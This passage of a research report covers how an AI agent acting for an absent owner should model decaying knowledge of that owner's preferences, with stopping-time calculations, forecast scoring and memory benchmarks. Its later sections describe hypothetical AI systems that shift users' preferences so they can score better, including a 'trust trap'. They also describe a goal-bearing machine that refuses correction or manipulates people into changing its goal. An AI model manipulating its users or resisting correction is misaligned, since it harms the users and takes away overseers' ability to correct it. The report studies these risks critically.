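| 20% | 60 months | 34 months | 62 months | 15 months |

*Stopping times, calculated from the random-walk model with s = 0.5.*

Averaging over the possible rates gives the posterior fatter tails than a single bell curve with the same variance. The slow rates keep most of the probability near the old estimate, while the fast one spreads some of it far away. Under a strict risk limit, nearly all of the risk comes from the fast rate, so the agent has to stop early. Under a loose limit, the slow rates matter more, and averaging can even let the agent continue for longer.

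Averaging over hazard rates with a known mean makes almost no difference at a 1% limit, because the early risk depends only on the average hazard. At a 10% limit, under the widest gamma distribution used earlier (α = 1, β = 20), an agent acting on a strong preference can wait 5.0 months instead of 4.5.

Doubt about the kind of change matters more. With a margin of 2 and a 1% limit, an agent that assumes a random walk with q = 0.3 can wait 5.4 months. If it gives a 10% probability to jumps with a hazard of 0.05, the wait falls to 3.1 months, and at 50% it falls to about 25 days.

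### Planning for the worst

A more cautious agent would assume the fastest plausible rate. With a 10% limit and a margin of 2, it would ask every six months instead of every 18 months. If each answer restored the original posterior, it would ask about ten questions in five years instead of three. For an owner whose true q is 0.15, the agent could have waited eight years before asking its first question.

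Averaging leaves some owners with a much higher chance of error than others. After 18 months, the chance of error is 10% on average, but it is 22% for owners whose preferences change fastest and less than 1% for those whose preferences change slowest. A firm that runs the agent for thousands of owners may find the average acceptable, but an owner in the fastest group who asked for a 10% limit has good reason to complain.

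Worst-case planning has a weakness: its answer depends entirely on the fastest rate in the range, which is usually the number with the least evidence behind it. Extending the range to include q = 1.2 cuts the six-month wait to six weeks, however unlikely that rate is. If the agent can put a dollar value on both mistakes and interruptions, it can instead look for the plan that never does much worse than the best plan for the true rate. In the donation example, suppose the ideal amount typically moves by somewhere between $2.50 and $10 a month. Checking every eight months then costs at most 25% more than the best plan for the true rate. Planning for the fastest rate means checking every four months, which costs more than twice as much as necessary if the true rate is $2.50.

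### How to test a decay model

An agent that predicts how its own knowledge will decay is making forecasts that its developers can score. Football forecasting has a well-developed method for doing this. *Dynamic Bayesian forecasting models of football match outcomes* estimates the drift in Scottish teams' strength from past matches, and its dynamic model forecasts later results better than a version without drift. Nguyen and Tran tested their system on 3,040 English Premier League matches, predicting each match only from earlier ones. They tuned it on some seasons and kept the last three for the final test. Their best version improved on standard Glicko-2 by about 4%. That version combined several changes, so the figure doesn't show how much the adjustments at turning points helped.

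For absences, the test could work like this:

1. Before a real absence, the agent records how likely each of its choices is to be right after one month, six months, a year and so on.
2. When the owner returns, the agent asks what they want before showing them its forecasts, and scores the forecasts against the answers.
3. To get more data, developers imitate absences by hiding recent records, as in the earlier test for choosing a discount. They also hide any rate that the agent learned from those records.
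4. They compare forecasts with outcomes separately for each length of absence.

The score should be a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected result to a forecaster who reports what they believe. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the choice was right, 0 if wrong), where lower is better. An agent that believes it is 80% likely to be right expects a score of 0.16 if it reports 80% and 0.18 if it reports 95%. Log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, penalizes overconfidence more severely. A wrong choice scores 1.6 after a forecast of 80% and 4.6 after one of 99%.

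The fourth step is necessary because errors at different lengths of absence can cancel out. Suppose an agent always reports 85% confidence, but its choices are right 95% of the time after a month and 75% of the time after a year. If its records contain equal numbers of choices from each, it will look perfectly calibrated overall.

Short absences are also a weak test. After one month in the original donation example, the chance of error is 2.8% if q is 0.15 and 4.3% if it is 0.3. Developers would need about 1,000 independent absences to tell the two values of q apart reliably. After a year the chances are 8% and 19%, and about 60 absences would be enough, but few developers will have many year-long gaps in their records. An imitation gap also isn't quite the same as a real one, because the owner was in contact all along and may have been reacting to what the agent did.

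### Owners who return because something changed

In practice, an absence often ends because the owner's preferences have changed. An owner who has lost faith in charity A is more likely to write than one who is still happy with it, so the agent hears disproportionately from owners who have changed their minds.

Suppose 20% of owners change their minds during a year, and 60% of those get in touch with the agent, compared with 20% of the rest. Then 43% of the owners the agent hears from have changed their minds, compared with only 11% of those who stay silent. An agent that treated the owners it hears from as typical would estimate a hazard of 0.047 a month when the true figure is 0.019, and would interrupt everyone two and a half times as often as it should.

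Medical researchers have the same problem with health records, because sicker patients see doctors more often. Farzanfar, Abumuamar and colleagues (2017), in *Longitudinal studies that use data collected as part of usual care*, warn that results can be biased if the timing of visits is related to the outcome, and that researchers rarely use the available corrections. *Mixed‐effects models for health care longitudinal data with an informative visiting process* develops one correction, a joint model of the illness and the visits. For an agent, this would mean estimating how changes of mind affect the chance that an owner writes, which is hard if it never learns whether the owners who didn't write changed their minds.

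*Multiply robust estimation of marginal structural models in observational studies* notes that clinical trials largely avoid the problem by fixing visit dates in advance. An agent's developers could likewise contact a random sample of owners on set dates, whether or not they have written. The developers would have to follow up with those who don't reply, because the bias can also be in the opposite direction. Owners who have stopped caring about either charity may never write again, and a model that learns only from replies will miss them.

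## What if the agent causes the change, or the earlier preference should count?

The models so far assume that an owner's preferences change for reasons unrelated to the agent, and that the agent should aim at what the owner wants now. Both assumptions can fail. An owner who returns and reads twelve cheerful monthly reports from the agent about charity A may like A more because of them. An owner may also have told the agent before leaving to ignore any later change of mind.

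### Preferences the agent can change

A Markov decision process is a standard model of decisions over time. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. The agent looks for the policy, or way of choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) by adding the person whom the agent serves. That person has a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function. The agent's action can change both the world and the person:

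P(next world state, next θ | world state, θ, action)

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores each conspiracy theory at −100 and doing nothing at zero. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his natural state. No policy is best according to both versions of Bob, so the designers have to decide whose scores count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives.

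| Objective | Whose scores count | Showing conspiracies three times | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show them |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | 300 | Show them |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | −300 | Do nothing |
| Natural shifts | Bob's as he would have been without the system | −300 | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's at each step, but the system may not alter how he changes | Forbidden | Do nothing |
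| Myopic | Bob's now, ignoring later steps | −100 for the first step | Do nothing |
| Privileged | Those of whichever Bob the designers consider correct | −300 or 300 | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob's, and none may do worse than under inaction | Forbidden | Do nothing |

*Totals calculated for a Bob who starts in his natural state.*

Doing nothing seems sensible here, but the objectives that recommend it have problems in other cases. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the initial-reward objective keeps him one. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. A myopic system will show clickbait because it ignores the later loss of trust. The constrained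 and ParetoUD objectives avoid these harms, but they often allow only inaction.

The formal structure also can't distinguish good influence from bad. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's conspiracy beliefs by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Most people would probably welcome that change, but it has the same structure as Bob's example with the labels on his two states swapped.

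### What common training methods reward

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble the riskier objectives. Training a recommender to maximize clicks over time is close to optimizing real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's comparisons of its answers is close to optimizing final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Learning someone's preferences once and then optimizing for them is close to optimizing initial reward.

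They prove that, in a simple class of two-state problems, real-time reward always favors influencing the person if the period is long enough and the person's average score afterwards would be higher than the best score available without influence. Their examples show that these failures are possible, but they didn't test how often such failures happen with real people. Some evidence suggests that exposure to AI changes what people want from it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that AI designed to seek a relationship with its users can increase their demand for AI companionship. It also warns that developers usually collect preferences from single interactions, where such AI is most appealing.

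In the earlier sections, we judged the donation agent by the owner's present margin, a measure called real-time reward. That is harmless only if the agent can't affect the margin. Suppose the owner now prefers B by 0.5. Paying B is worth 0.5 a month, but if the agent could talk the owner into preferring A by 2, paying A would then be worth 2 a month.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the DR-MDP but also find ParetoUD too cautious. They consider influence unavoidable and propose limiting it. Their system maximizes the person's estimated well-being within limits on how far it may shift their preferences or beliefs and how much conflict it may create between their short-term wants and longer-term values. Another constraint is that the person, looking back at the end, doesn't regret what happened.

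That last test can't work alone, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse what happened to him. It depends on the limits on manipulation, which someone still has to set. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) likewise says it is hard in practice to distinguish legitimate preference change from undue influence. Asking for consent in advance may not solve the problem either. In *New circumstances, new values?*, Armstrong (2017) points out that people approve of a pleasant ten-minute conversation and disapprove of brainwashing, but a sufficiently capable AI might do both at once.

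### Forecasts that make themselves true

One way an agent could change its owner's preferences is through the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more after seeing them more often. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, model it as a move towards whatever the system shows:

new preference = old preference + g × (content shown − old preference)

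In their simulations g is 0.1, so each exposure closes a tenth of the gap.

Suppose the donation agent still thinks its owner's margin is 1, but the margin has fallen to −0.5 during the owner's year away. When the owner returns, the agent sends reports that present A as favorably as the old margin implies. After four reports the owner barely prefers A again, and after twelve the margin is 0.58. If developers then check the agent's estimate, they will find an error of 0.42, although the error was 1.5 when the owner returned.

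The agent will also underestimate the rate of decay. If owners always read twelve such reports before anyone asks what they want, every change during the absence will appear at 28% of its true size. If the true q is 0.3, the agent would estimate it as about 0.085. With a 10% limit on the chance of error, it would then act for about 50 months without asking, when it should stop after four.

The size of the effect in real life is uncertain. Curmei and colleagues describe an experiment with pictures of fictitious products, in which each extra exposure raised people's ratings of a product's shape by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the shape was, the increase was only 0.03. They don't claim that their equation fits real recommender data.

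Exposure effects may also fade. Curmei and colleagues model hedonic adaptation, the tendency of feelings to return to a usual level, as mean reversion to a personal average. If the owner's average is now −0.5 and the margin moves a tenth of the way back to it at each step after the reports stop, the owner will prefer B again after eight steps. Developers could detect some of this influence by asking the owner again later.

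Machine-learning researchers call a forecast that affects its own outcome a performative prediction, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) counts self-fulfilling prophecies as one kind. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. A hospital reserves radiotherapy for the patients whom a model expects to live longest and withholds it from those with fast-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would have benefited die sooner. The model still separates long survivors from short ones at least as well as before.

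They also show that, in their setting, if a model's probabilities are accurate both before and after a hospital starts using it, the model has changed nothing and so was useless for choosing treatments. An agent is different because it usually shouldn't be trying to change the preferences it predicts.

Testing an agent on its current owners can hide its influence on their preferences. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a worst case in which the people in the sample fulfill a model's predictions while the wider population does the opposite. An agent that has shaped its current owners' tastes could look accurate on all of them and still fail with new owners.

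### Influence before the absence

An agent in regular contact can hold its owner's preferences back without any visible error. Tomašev and colleagues model a user whose circumstances keep changing, so that the values that would suit the user best move at a speed v. The user adapts to those circumstances at rate b. An assistant learns the user's values at rate r, but also pulls the user towards its own slightly outdated picture of them, with strength a. In the long run

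assistant's measured error = v/r

user's lag behind circumstances = v(a + r)/(rb)

The pull a appears only in the second formula. The table uses the paper's default values of v = 0.002, r = 0.1 and b = 0.05.

| Strength of pull | Assistant's measured error | User's lag behind circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

With the strongest pull, the user lags six times as far behind as with no pull, but the assistant's picture of the user looks just as accurate. Tomašev and colleagues call this kind of situation a "trust trap" because, in their model, people stop using an assistant only when it misrepresents their current values.

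The model has another consequence for an absent owner, which Tomašev and colleagues don't discuss. When contact ends, the pull ends too, and the owner starts to catch up. With a pull of 0.5, the owner's values had been moving at 0.002 per step, and they now move at 0.05 × 0.24 = 0.012 per step. If the agent measured the rate of change during contact, its estimate would be six times too low at the start of the absence, when the agent begins to rely on it.

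To detect this, developers would need a comparison group. Carroll and colleagues define influence as the difference between how a person's preferences change and how they would have changed if the system had done nothing. Developers could estimate that difference by giving some randomly chosen owners an agent that makes payments but sends no reports or suggestions, and comparing changes in their preferences with changes in other owners' preferences.

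### Should a past instruction bind?

Even an agent that has no influence on its principal's preferences has to know whether to serve the earlier or the later ones. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who for health reasons asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

Alice's first request is a self-binding instruction, like Ulysses' order that his crew keep him tied to the mast. She gave it because she expected to change her mind. A model of decaying preferences would correctly predict her craving, but that prediction can't be a reason to drop the instruction, since the instruction was meant to guard against that craving.

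Advance directives, in which people state what medical treatment they would want if they could no longer decide, raise a harder version of the problem. Suppose someone refuses life-prolonging treatment in the event of severe dementia, then develops it and seems content. Doctors can follow the directive out of respect for the person who was able to weigh the decision, or set it aside out of respect for the person who now has to live or die with the result. Better evidence about how stable treatment wishes are wouldn't settle this, because people can agree that the wishes have changed and still disagree about which ones should count.

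The reason for a change may matter more than the change itself. Alice's old instruction has lost its purpose if her doctor has told her that her health problem is gone, but not if she is just hungry. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that AI should follow "legitimate" changes in moral judgments but might ignore others, and that this requires understanding what caused them.

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, gives a general reason why old commitments might weaken. On his view, personal identity consists of psychological and physical connections that come in degrees. The fewer connections someone has to their earlier self, the less that self's commitments bind them. The authority of a principal's earlier preferences would then decay as well as the agent's knowledge of the principal's preferences, and at a different rate. A religious conversion might cut many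 connections in a month, while someone else could stay closely connected to their earlier self for thirty years.

### Weighing different selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew argues that a person facing such a choice should use a weighted average of the utilities of their different selves. He describes himself as a "corporate entity" made up of selves with different values. A past self can have a claim when it made a sacrifice that benefits the present self. For example, if an owner worked overtime for years to build up a donation fund, their later self, who enjoys control of the money, may owe something to the earlier self's wishes.

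Averaging can also reward changing people's values. Goldstein, a philosopher who applies Pettigrew's theory to AI, imagines a machine that has made 500 paperclips and values each at 1. It can either make 500 more, for a total value of 1,000, or let people change its goal to staples, make 500 of those, and value each at 10. Its present self values the second outcome at 500 and its future self values it at 5,000. With equal weights the average is 2,750, which is more than 1,000, so the machine accepts the change.

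That apparent success for human control depends on the new goal being easier to satisfy. If a staple were worth only 1, both selves would value the change at 500 and the machine would refuse. When staples are worth 10, the machine has a reason to manipulate people into changing its goal. Pettigrew answers this kind of problem by giving less weight to selves whose values are further from the current ones. In Goldstein's example, the incentive disappears if the future self's weight falls below one-ninth, but the machine then also refuses a correction that people really want.

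### Why the latest order should win

Goldstein calls an AI corrigible if it lets people change its goals. Such an agent should presumably follow today's order over a conflicting one from last week. One explanation is that the owner knows more today. But the owner will probably know even more next week. By the same reasoning, the agent could refuse today's order because it expects a different one later, which would make it very hard to correct.

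A better explanation is that the owner must remain able to correct the agent. If the agent gave every order equal weight forever, an owner who changed their mind after 364 daily orders to pay A would have to give 365 orders to pay B before the agent switched. This isn't a similar reason to favor the owner's future preferences, because the owner can give new orders next week, as long as the agent hasn't done anything irreversible in the meantime.

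This reasoning allows for some delay before the assistant obeys. Alice could ask it to wait a day before acting on any request to cancel her food rule. That would protect her from a craving and leave her in control. But a ten-year delay would block nearly every change of mind, including good ones.

If the owner is absent, every order is from the past, so an agent that obeyed only the owner's present orders would do nothing. If it instead acts on a guess about what the owner would say now, it loses its reason to accept correction once it becomes certain of that guess, as in the off-switch game. The safer rule is to treat the latest order as standing until the owner changes it, however old it is. The agent can then use the decay model to decide when to ask for a new order or avoid irreversible steps, but not to replace the old order.

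### When the age of the evidence matters

The choice between past and present wishes determines how much drift matters. Suppose the agent should act on a weighted average of the owner's margin at last contact, with weight w, and the present margin, with weight 1 − w. Only the second part drifts, so under a random walk

variance after t months = s² + (1 − w)²q²t

| Weight on the past owner | Chance of choosing wrongly after a year | Wait under a 10% limit |
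|---|---|---|
| 0 (only present wishes count) | 19% | 4 months |
| 0.5 | 8% | 16 months |
| 1 (the past preference binds) | 2.3% | No limit |

*Calculated with m = 1, s = 0.5 and q = 0.3. "Wrongly" means against the weighted average.*

If the past owner's authority also fades, as Parfit's view suggests, decay matters again. If the weight given to that authority starts at 0.5 and halves every five years, the wait falls from 16 months to about 12.

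Giving authority to the future owner makes the problem worse. If the agent should serve whatever its owner will want a year from now, then even on the day of last contact it has a 19% chance of choosing wrongly. It would also have a year to influence the preferences used to judge it.

When a past instruction is binding, the owner's current wishes no longer decide what the agent should do, so growing uncertainty about them doesn't matter. The agent may still be unsure what the instruction meant, or whether the owner had the current situation in mind. For example, an order to keep paying A "whatever I say later" doesn't cover what to do if A closes down.

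## Do current AI assistants stop relying on outdated preferences?

An assistant may have to give up an old preference because it receives news or because a long time passes without any. News, such as a message that its owner has joined an animal sanctuary, may imply that the owner wants something different. After a year without news, the assistant should still be less sure of what the owner wants. In a filter, the update step handles news and the prediction step handles the passage of time, so an assistant could be good at one and bad at the other.

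Researchers can test how an assistant handles news by hiding a clue in a conversation and checking whether the assistant's answers change. To test how it handles silence, they would have to keep the conversation the same and change only the date. Nearly all the results below concern news.

### Working out that a preference has changed

HorizonBench, the test for which Li and colleagues surveyed preference change, has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users. Each user has talked with an assistant for six months, averaging about 4,300 turns. Some life events change a few of the user's preferences, and the user mentions the event without saying what they now want. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model must choose from five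 replies, including one that suits her new preference and one that suits her old one.

Li and colleagues gave 200 questions about changed preferences to two recent models, with different amounts of help.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full six-month history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
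| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

*Share of correct answers. Random guessing would score 20%.*

Neither model did better when it had only a few pages to read, so the length of the history wasn't the problem. Adding a sentence that stated the change raised the scores by 22 and 11 points, so both models had trouble inferring the change from the event. But GPT-6 Astra still missed half the questions when the change was stated, so inference can't be its only difficulty.

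People find the inference easier than the models do. Three annotators read the old preference and what the user said about the event, then chose among five possible new preferences. The majority picked the intended preference on 87% of 60 questions. The annotators' task was also simpler than the models', because they compared short descriptions of preferences rather than full replies.

Li and colleagues also ran all 4,245 questions on 25 older models. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%. If a model's mistakes were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, the one based on the outdated preference would account for 25% of them. It accounted for more than that in all 25 models, and for 29.2% on average. The excess is small, and the comparison assumes that the four wrong replies are otherwise equally likely to be chosen. The models were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed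 preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of their errors came from a more general difficulty in working out what the user wanted.

The models also made poor use of repeated evidence. Under Bayes' rule, each conversation that reflects the new preference should make it more probable. Three models wrote the test's conversation histories. In the histories from two of them, average accuracy was lower when the new preference appeared more often than the old one (21.5% against 29.2%, and 20.8% against 34.4%). In the third model's histories, it was slightly higher.

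Search tools made the problem worse. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, while picking turns at random would have found it for 22.1%. A conversation about becoming a chief executive, for example, shares few words with a question about being respected or liked.

A high score on HorizonBench wouldn't show that an assistant revises its beliefs by the right amount. About 59% of the benchmark's questions concern a preference that has changed, but in Li and colleagues' survey of real people, only about 7.6% of the preferences that participants had linked to an event changed a lot. Starting from that lower rate, an assistant should conclude that a preference has changed only if the news it receives is at least twelve times as likely when the preference has changed as when it hasn't. An assistant tuned to HorizonBench could therefore drop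 preferences that its owner still holds.

### Why some models score below chance

Ten of the 25 models scored below 20%, worse than random guessing, because Li and colleagues removed questions a model could answer without knowing the user. They showed each of 45,006 candidate questions to five models without the full history and kept only the questions that all five got wrong.

If the five models had guessed at random, about a third of the questions would have remained (0.8⁵ = 33%). Only 9.4% did, so the models must have identified many of the right replies from their wording. In the remaining questions, the right reply tends to look less natural than the wrong ones. A model that ignores the history and picks the most natural reply will therefore do worse than chance (20%), even when the preference never changed. GPT-5 mini scored 13.3% on unchanged preferences. At least three of the filtering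 models were also among the 25 tested, which may have lowered their scores further.

When Li and colleagues loosened their filter to keep every question that at least three of the five models got wrong, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points. Models still did worse on changed preferences, and the outdated reply made up 54% of their errors. The raw scores are therefore weak evidence of how often an assistant would fail a real owner, but the models' tendency to choose outdated replies doesn't depend on the strict filter.

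### Questions that assume the old answer

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether models notice that a remembered fact no longer holds. In one of their 400 scenarios, a user says that they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The researchers then test the model in three ways:

- They ask directly whether the user still cycles to work.
- They make a request that assumes the old answer, such as a maintenance plan for the bike that the user "rides every day".
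- They ask for something that depends on the new situation without mentioning it, such as a commuting plan for the week.

| System | Direct question | False assumption | Planning request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59% | 4% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 2% | 23% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini with the CUPMEM memory system | 90% | 76.5% | 37.5% |

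*Share of responses that took the change into account, averaged over the two kinds of scenario in the test.*

These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. The gap between the columns is more informative than the scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified that the user had stopped cycling, but it accepted the false assumption in nearly four out of five cases.

The test with a false assumption may be the most realistic of the three for an agent with an absent owner. Such an agent has a scheduled task like "make this month's donation to charity A", which presupposes that the owner still prefers A, and nobody asks the agent whether that is true.

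Models also did worse when a change in one part of the user's life affected another. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 92% of the direct questions correctly when the new evidence concerned the same fact as the old, such as a user in Seattle setting up utilities in Portland. It answered 69% correctly when it had to infer a change in one fact from evidence about another, such as how an injury affected the user's commute. An agent that uses event-based hazards needs the same kind of reasoning to know which preferences an event puts in doubt.

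Some of the intended conclusions seem too strong. In one scenario, a user who had grown used to life in Portland finds a bark scorpion in their boot, and the model is expected to infer that they no longer live there. But the user might be on holiday in Arizona. By Bayes' rule, the scorpion should lower the model's confidence that the user still lives in Portland, perhaps a lot, but it would probably be best to ask whether they have moved.

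### When the user has stated the change

Models can return an old preference even when the user has explicitly stated the new one. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of updates to the same item, such as a diet that changes from gluten-free to Mediterranean, and asked for the latest value. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered almost perfectly on equally long texts without updates. With updates, 331 of its 333 wrong answers were earlier values of the same item.

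Newer models can handle many more updates. With 256 old values in the text, GPT-4o gave an old one in 32 of 36 cases, while GPT-5 got all 36 right. But recent models still fail when the updates depend on one another. After reading warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18 of 40. Another nine of Opus's attempts ran out of space. Both models got all 40 right when they could read the final state directly.

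Guo and colleagues then looked for the current value inside the smaller models by training a simple classifier to read each model's activations at the moment it answered. When Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value, the classifier still assigned the current one an average probability of 85%, so the model had kept the new information but selected the wrong version.

They trace the error to attention, the weighting that a language model gives to earlier parts of a text as it writes. In their simplified mathematical model, the chance of copying a value equals its share of the attention. Suppose that the current value has an attention score 2 points higher than each of k old values. Then

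P(copy the current value) = e² / (e² + k)

The current value gets 88% of the attention when there is one old value, 48% when there are eight and 10% when there are 64. Each old value gets less attention than the current one, but together they can get more.

If an owner has changed their mind 64 times and clearly says today that they want B, an agent using a filter should be almost sure that they want B today. The earlier changes are a reason to expect that B won't last. In the attention model, those changes instead make the agent more likely to get today's preference wrong.

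When someone asked directly for the current value, Guo and colleagues could correct most of these errors without retraining by redirecting the model's attention to that value. This helps only if the text contains the current value, which it won't if the owner changed their mind while away.

HorizonBench asks models to choose from five replies, but real owners rarely give their assistants a list of replies. Results from another test of changing preferences suggest that HorizonBench may therefore understate how much models rely on old preferences. On that test, Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate with multiple-choice and free-form questions, but relying on old preferences accounted for 29% of its errors in multiple choice and 82% in free-form answers.

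### What memory systems do with age

Many assistants store what they learn about a user in a separate memory, and some recent designs also record whether each memory still holds. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores each belief with its evidence, its scope (the situations where it applies) and its status. Because the system records scope, an order for oat milk "for this delivery only" doesn't affect later shopping. A belief's status can be active, superseded by a newer preference, or retracted at the user's request.

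These fields correspond loosely to parts of the formal models. The evidence field roughly indicates how wide the posterior should be, and the scope field partly serves as a situation kernel. Lu and colleagues start from the standard filter equation, but they use it only as a guide and never calculate a probability.

The filter advances one step per interaction, however much time has passed, so two messages a year apart count the same as two messages a minute apart. It doesn't advance during an absence. The system also reuses its stored answer when the history and the request are the same. If nothing new enters the log, an agent that makes the same request every month gets back the same beliefs, with the same status.

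On PersonaMem-v2, a test of personalized answers that includes changed preferences and requests to forget, HabitusMem scored 53.7% with one model and 48.4% with another, compared with 48.9% and 43.8% for the best competing compact memory. HabitusMem's evidence, scope and status fields added only 1.3 and 1.9 points over plain text. Most of the improvement came from training the system to write down what the current request needed.

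Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a system that tracks how an agent's memories depend on one another. Suppose an agent has noted that a hotel has rooms on January 10, concluded that the hotel suits the trip, and planned around it. If the hotel then sells out, the system marks the original note as superseded, the conclusion as needing verification and the plan as historical. Memories that don't depend on the note stay active, even if they use similar words.

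This resembles the jump model in which one event changes several preferences at once, except that the links determine which ones. Identifying the links is the hard part, and Wang and colleagues supplied them by hand in their test of 100 cases, so the results don't show whether a system could work out for itself that a new job affects an owner's travel plans but not their choice of charity. Tracing the links reduced wrong final answers from 11 to 3, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

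PACMI labels a memory "needs verification" only in response to new evidence, even after a long silence from the user. The label moves the memory slightly down the search rankings but doesn't prompt the agent to verify anything with the user. Newer memories also rank higher, but the system always passes on the five best matches, so if every memory is two years old, the agent will receive five two-year-old memories.

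CUPMEM, the prototype that Chao and colleagues built after running their tests, comes closest to representing lost confidence. After each new conversation, it keeps each affected memory, replaces it, or marks it as outdated or unknown. "Unknown" means that the old value is no longer safe to use and nothing has replaced it, much as an agent falls back on the baseline after a jump. CUPMEM raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68%.

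CUPMEM still can't mark a memory as outdated until there is a new conversation. Its labels also have no natural way to represent recovery. A broken leg usually heals within months, so the old memory about cycling will probably become accurate again. A mean-reverting model with a personal average would gradually restore confidence in that memory, but a memory marked as outdated may stay that way until the user mentions cycling again.

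None of these three designs lowers a memory's status just because time has passed. A rule that does so would be fairly simple to add, though choosing its hazard rates would be much harder. The system could store the date on which the owner last confirmed each preference, along with a hazard rate for that kind of preference. Using the earlier stopping-time formula for jumps, with a 10% limit on the chance of error, it would mark a strong preference "needs verification" after 22 months at a hazard of 0.01 a month and after about five weeks at 0.2.

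### Measuring doubt

Many tests reward an assistant for following a preference. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, a 2025 benchmark, found that without special prompting, most of the models it covered followed a stated preference less than 10% of the time after ten turns of conversation. Those scores are old, but the measure still gives the same low score to an assistant that hesitates because it forgot a preference and one that hesitates because the preference is three years old. PersonaMem-v2 rewards assistants for dropping a preference, but only after the user asks them to. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), which tests agents on longer tasks, covers explicitly announced corrections but not unannounced changes.

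A forced-choice test can't reveal a loss of confidence, even in principle. Suppose a preference has five equally common values and is redrawn at random from them with a hazard of 0.05 a month. After a year of silence, an ideal agent should give the old value a probability of 64% and each of the others 9%. After five years, the figures are 24% and 19%. The old value is still the best answer, so this agent would choose the same reply as one that never doubted its memory. Telling the two agents apart requires asking for a probability or letting them do something other than answer.

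HorizonBench doesn't let models ask the user. Some other tests do, and models can be good at asking when something is obviously missing. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) gave models 1,080 tasks, half of which required them to ask for missing information or relax an impossible constraint before going on. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right step 95% of the time, and reminding it that it could ask made almost no difference. But an outdated preference doesn't look like missing information, because the assistant's memory contains an answer and nothing about it looks wrong.

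An assistant that asked about everything would also be annoying. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), people compared possible responses to 500 dialogues that differed in how much was known about the user's preference. Responses that asked for the preference were favored only 2.4% of the time in one of these conditions and 27% of the time in another. A good test therefore has to penalize unnecessary questions as well as misplaced confidence.

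*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that already makes this trade-off. Before preparing a user's breakfast, it repeatedly compares the value of asking another question with the value of acting on what it knows, and acts once that looks better. It makes the same comparison as the donation agent, but within a single task. To handle an absence, it would need a prediction step before the comparison, so that a breakfast preference from last year counted for less than one from yesterday.
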